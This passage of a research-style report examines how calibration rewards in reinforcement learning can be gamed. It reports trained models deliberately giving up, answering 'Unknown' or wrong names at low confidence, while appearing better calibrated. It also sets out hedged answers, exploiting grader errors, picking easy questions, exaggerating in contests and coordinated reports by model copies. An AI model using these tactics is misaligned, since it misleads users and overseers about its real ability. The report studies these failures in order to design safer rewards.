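Damani and colleagues pointed out that a log reward can encourage wrong answers, but they did not show this happening on practical datasets. Tan and colleagues looked for the effect by training Qwen 2.5 3B on two collections of mathematics problems (BigMath and DeepMath-103K), HotpotQA, and a modified HotpotQA. They also trained Qwen 3 4B and Google's Gemma 4 E2B on some of these datasets.

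As in the RLCR experiment, the modified HotpotQA left out some of the sources needed to answer. Easy questions kept both needed sources, medium ones lost one, and hard ones lost both. Every question had a right answer, and "Unknown" counted as wrong.

| Reward for Qwen 2.5 3B | Accuracy on easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier term, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
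| Correctness and Brier term, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log term, full weight | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness and log term, weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Brier score alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unsafe rewards caused the largest relative drop in accuracy on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. The log reward reduced accuracy more than the Brier reward with k = 2, which also fits the theory because the log reward makes a deliberate error worthwhile on more questions. The prompt included the fact that the score depended on correctness and confidence but not the formula, so the model must have learned this behaviour from the rewards.

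Hand-picked examples from the last training step with k = 2 illustrate this behavior. For one question, the model gave the name of a British television company in all eight responses, with 60% or 70% confidence. For another, it answered "Hog" twice with similar confidence and gave replies such as "Unknown" six times with 0% confidence. For a third, it gave only replies such as "Unknown", with 0% confidence.

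The other two models behaved similarly in most cases. The table gives their results on the hard questions. A separate language model counted the abstentions.

| Reward | Qwen 3 4B: accuracy | Abstained | Gemma 4 E2B: accuracy | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 21.3% | 6% | 16.9% | 0.3% |
| Brier term, k = 1 | 18.9% | 25% | 21.0% | 3% |
| Brier term, k = 2 | 13.8% | 53% | 6.7% | 67% |
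| Log term, full weight | 10.5% | 66% | 18.1% | 9% |

Qwen 3 4B still abstained on a quarter of the hard questions under the safe reward, about as often as before training, probably because that reward gives it little incentive to guess. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.10 on average under correctness-only reward but only 0.01 under the safe reward with k = 1, barely more than answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

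An unsafe reward didn't always lead to hacking. Gemma showed no sign of it with the log term, although in theory the incentive was stronger than with k = 2. Neither unsafe reward caused hacking on plain HotpotQA, or when Qwen 3 4B trained on DeepMath. But when Qwen 2.5 3B trained on DeepMath, both rewards drove its accuracy to zero, even on the easy problems, about half of which it learned to solve under correctness-only reward. Its low starting accuracy may explain this. Before this training, it solved only 16% of the DeepMath problems, compared with 44% on plain HotpotQA. Giving up therefore earned more reward than trying on most DeepMath problems, and once the model gave up, it couldn't improve.

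### Why the usual measures miss it

A developer could easily mistake a model that hacked the scoring for a success, because the models that did so had the best confidence scores on the hard questions.

| Reward for Qwen 2.5 3B, hard questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 21.0% | 0.74 | 0.53 | −0.520 |
| Brier term, k = 1 | 20.3% | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.043 |
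| Brier term, k = 2 | 9.6% | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.033 |
| Log term, full weight | 2.0% | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.005 |

A model can easily be calibrated about "Unknown" and rank it below a real answer. The safe reward comes first in the last column, average RLCR reward, because RLCR also gives credit for correct answers.

Comparing accuracy before and after training doesn't reliably reveal the problem either. With k = 2, overall accuracy on the modified HotpotQA rose from 27.9% to 28.6%, while ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.04. A second copy trained for correctness alone reached 42.0%, and only that comparison shows how much the model had failed to learn. Tan and colleagues warn that selective hacking can go unnoticed in this way.

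Some developers may not mind a model that says "Unknown" when it is less than 50% sure. With k = 2, the reward works much like a test that deducts 1 point for errors. But the reward doesn't distinguish "Unknown" from a false name given with 0% confidence, and the false name would mislead a user who reads only the answer. Saying "Unknown" also loses information, because a guess labelled "20% sure" can give a researcher a lead to check.

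### Limiting the log score

The log reward is unsafe because a right answer at very low confidence loses so much. One remedy is to limit how low the confidence can go, usually called clipping, but clipping works only if the weight of the log term matches the limit. If the lowest possible confidence is m and the weight is w, the test at the lowest confidence requires

1 + w ln m ≥ w ln(1 − m), or w ≤ 1/ln((1 − m)/m).

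Tan and colleagues' models reported whole numbers from 0 to 100, which the program converted into probabilities from about 0.5% to 99.5%. The log reward was therefore limited even at full weight, but Qwen 2.5 3B still exploited the reward. With a minimum of 0.5%, the weight can be at most about 0.19. At that weight, accuracy on the modified HotpotQA returned to nearly the correctness-only level. Keeping the full weight would have required a minimum confidence of 27%, which would prevent the model from reporting that an answer is probably wrong.

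### Safe rewards that lean one way

Tan and colleagues ranked eight rewards that pass the test from the most lenient on overconfidence to the strictest. Correctness-only reward is at the lenient end, and the reward that gives every answer-or-abstain bet equal weight is at the strict end. The RLCR reward, with k = 1, is in the middle and treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike.

The table shows six of the eight for Qwen 2.5 3B. The gap is average confidence minus accuracy, so a positive number means overconfidence.

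| Reward | BigMath accuracy | Gap | DeepMath accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.4% | +32 points | 42.4% | +57 points |
| Very lenient on overconfidence | 67.0% | +18 | 42.0% | +8 |
| Mildly lenient on overconfidence | 66.9% | +4 | 42.9% | +1 |
| RLCR (k = 1) | 66.8% | +2 | 40.6% | −1 |
| Stricter on overconfidence | 67.7% | −4 | 39.2% | −4 |
| Equal weight for every bet | 66.8% | +1 | 26.4% | −3 |

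On BigMath, the choice of reward hardly affected accuracy. On DeepMath, the strictest reward reduced the model's right answers by more than a third, even though the model can never gain from a deliberate error under that reward. Tan and colleagues suggest that an initially overconfident model at first gets more reward by giving low-confidence responses, which leaves it with fewer right answers to learn from. A mildly lenient reward may be better for hard problems, since on DeepMath it gave almost the same calibration as RLCR and slightly higher accuracy.

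### Easy questions and vague answers

A model that can choose its questions can raise its average score by skipping those it is less sure of, even if it reports its confidence honestly. Under the RLCR reward, an answer with honest confidence p earns p² on average. A model that is 90% sure of one answer and 50% sure of another therefore averages 0.81 if it answers only the first and 0.53 if it answers both. Fixing the list of questions and scoring skipped ones as zero removes this advantage, because answering both then earns an expected total of 1.06, compared with 0.81 for answering only the first.

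A model can also raise its score by giving vague answers. Suppose it is 40% sure of the year in which someone was born and 90% sure of the decade. If the grader accepts "the 1960s", the vague answer earns 0.81 on average and the exact one 0.16, even though both confidence reports are honest. A tester can prevent this by stating the required precision in the question and giving less precise answers only partial credit or none.

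Both routes follow from the arithmetic rather than from experiments on language models. They matter most for open-ended work, such as reports and forecasts, where a model chooses what to claim.

### Hedges and grading errors

A reward depends on whether a grader marks the answer right, which can differ from whether it is right. Suppose a model is 60% sure that Fincher directed a film and 25% sure that Tarantino did. If the grader accepts any reply that contains the right name, answering "Fincher or Tarantino" raises the chance of passing from 60% to 85% and the average RLCR reward from 0.36 to 0.72. AA-Omniscience's grading rules count such a reply as not attempted. A training program can instead require one answer in a marked field.

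Graders don't always agree on whether an evasive reply counts as an abstention. Tan and colleagues had two language models judge the untrained Gemma's replies to the hard questions, and one classed 42% as abstentions and the other 59%. On a test that deducts points for errors but not for abstentions, the choice of judge would therefore change the score considerably. These results don't show that a model has learned to exploit the disagreement.

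Simple grading programs make errors too. For HotpotQA, Tan and colleagues accepted an answer if its word overlap with the reference scored above 0.7. By that standard, "University of South Carolina" passes when the right answer is "University of North Carolina", because three of the four words match. Damani and colleagues required an exact match on HotpotQA, which can reject correct answers. In the training example, the model's responses give the television company's name both with and without "Limited" at the end, and an exact match with a single reference can accept only one of these.

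Even without any exploitation, grading errors distort what a model learns to report. If a program rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, an answer with a 90% chance of being right has a chance of passing of

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815.

A proper reward then trains the model to report about 82% confidence. Tan and colleagues list this as a limitation, and in one prompt they told models to consider "ambiguities in answer or grading" when assessing their uncertainty. They also tried to remove yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions from DeepMath, partly because a program can't easily check whether the reasoning behind a short answer is sound.

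If a grading program's errors are predictable, a model could learn to produce wrong answers that the program accepts, and to report high confidence in them. The best protection is a second measure that plays no part in training, such as a sample graded by hand. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies strategic abstention by legal reasoning models, tracks a separate score of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 when the program can't find an answer. Such checks can also measure the wrong thing. The paper also tracks how "lawyerly" a response looks, but that score turned out to depend almost entirely on length.

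### The same number every time

A model can also report its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, and expected calibration error doesn't penalize this. A strictly proper reward does, but only by as much as the model could gain by distinguishing answers that are more likely to be correct from those that are less likely, and that gain may be very small.

Qwen 2.5 3B reported almost the same average confidence at every difficulty level when Tan and colleagues trained it on DeepMath with the reward that was very lenient on overconfidence. Its average confidence was 52% on easy problems, 50% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones, while its accuracy was 53%, 39% and 42%. The ECE was a respectable 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.54. Under a Brier reward, distinguishing the three levels would have earned only about 0.002 points more per question than always reporting the average, so even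 a stricter reward would have provided little incentive to vary confidence with difficulty.

In some runs on the modified HotpotQA, including one with the RLCR reward, average confidence settled at about 10% for hundreds of training steps while accuracy kept improving. In one response, the model wrote that its answer came directly from a source, then gave its confidence as 10, probably on a scale of 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100. The problem mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs, so it looks like a training accident, not a way of gaming the reward. The remedies are to check the AUROC as well as the ECE, and whether the stated confidence agrees with the written explanation.

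### Competing for first place

Proper scoring rules reward honesty when forecasters want the highest average score, but exaggeration can be the better strategy in a contest, where they want to outscore everyone else.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters who think an event is 80% and 90% likely, respectively. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks is 20% likely. By reporting 95% instead, the first would win whenever the event happens, and so would expect an 80% chance of winning.

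The effect can be large when many forecasters compete. Suppose 100 models forecast ten independent events, each with a true probability of 70%, and the lowest total squared error wins. If all of them report 70%, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of the prize. Now suppose one of them reports 100% for every event. It beats the others if at least nine of the events happen, so its chance of winning rises to about 15%, even though its expected total error also rises, from 2.1 to 3.0.

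According to Witkowski and colleagues, Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in 2007 that forecasters who care about their rank as well as their score typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games aimed for a high rank by modelling what the other entrants were likely to submit, then searching for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

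Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. Their solution is a lottery in which better scores buy better chances. With two forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each one's chance of winning can be

1/2 + (own score − other's score)/2.

If the score is 1 minus the squared error, the forecaster who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting honestly and a 49.4% chance by reporting 95%. But the worse forecaster often wins. A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. Honesty remains the best strategy if knowing the outcome of one event wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others.

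This evidence comes from theory and human contests, but the same incentive would apply to a company that tunes its model's confidence to reach the top of a forecasting leaderboard. Reporting scores with their margins of error, and not singling out a winner, would weaken that incentive.

### Forecasters who coordinate

Forecasters can also gain by agreeing on what to report. In *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, Chun and Shachter (2012) consider two forecasters who give an event probabilities of 20% and 80%. If they report honestly under the Brier score, one has a squared error of 0.64 and the other 0.04, for a total of 0.68. If both report 50%, each has an error of 0.25, for a total of 0.50. Agreeing on 50% therefore lowers their total error by 0.18 whether or not the event happens, and the tester never learns that they disagreed.

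Chun and Shachter prove that forecasters who disagree about a yes-or-no event can raise their combined score under any strictly proper rule by agreeing on a shared report. Under the Brier score, the best shared report is the average of their beliefs, and the gain grows with the square of their disagreement. Two forecasters at 40% and 60% would gain only 0.02 points. The weighted-score mechanism, in which forecasters put up stakes and the payouts sum to zero, has the same weakness unless the group includes every participant.

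The two forecasters don't share the gain equally. If the event happens, the one who believed 80% does worse by reporting 50%, so they need a way to split their winnings. A common owner would solve that problem. A company that entered several models in a paid forecasting pool could replace their separate forecasts with one average and collect more in total. Copies of a model could do the same if a developer rewarded them for their combined score. Chun and Shachter proved the result for forecasters in general and didn't test it on language models.

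Some payment schemes make honesty best for each forecaster and also stop any group from guaranteeing itself a gain by coordinating, which Chun and Shachter had thought unlikely to be possible. Neyman and Roughgarden published one such scheme in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021), and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a class of them. Under the 2021 scheme, forecasters could still coordinate in a way that each expected to profit from, though without a guarantee. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (Edwards, 2024) presents schemes that prevent this too. A tester who doesn't need several forecasts of the same event can more simply give each model different questions.
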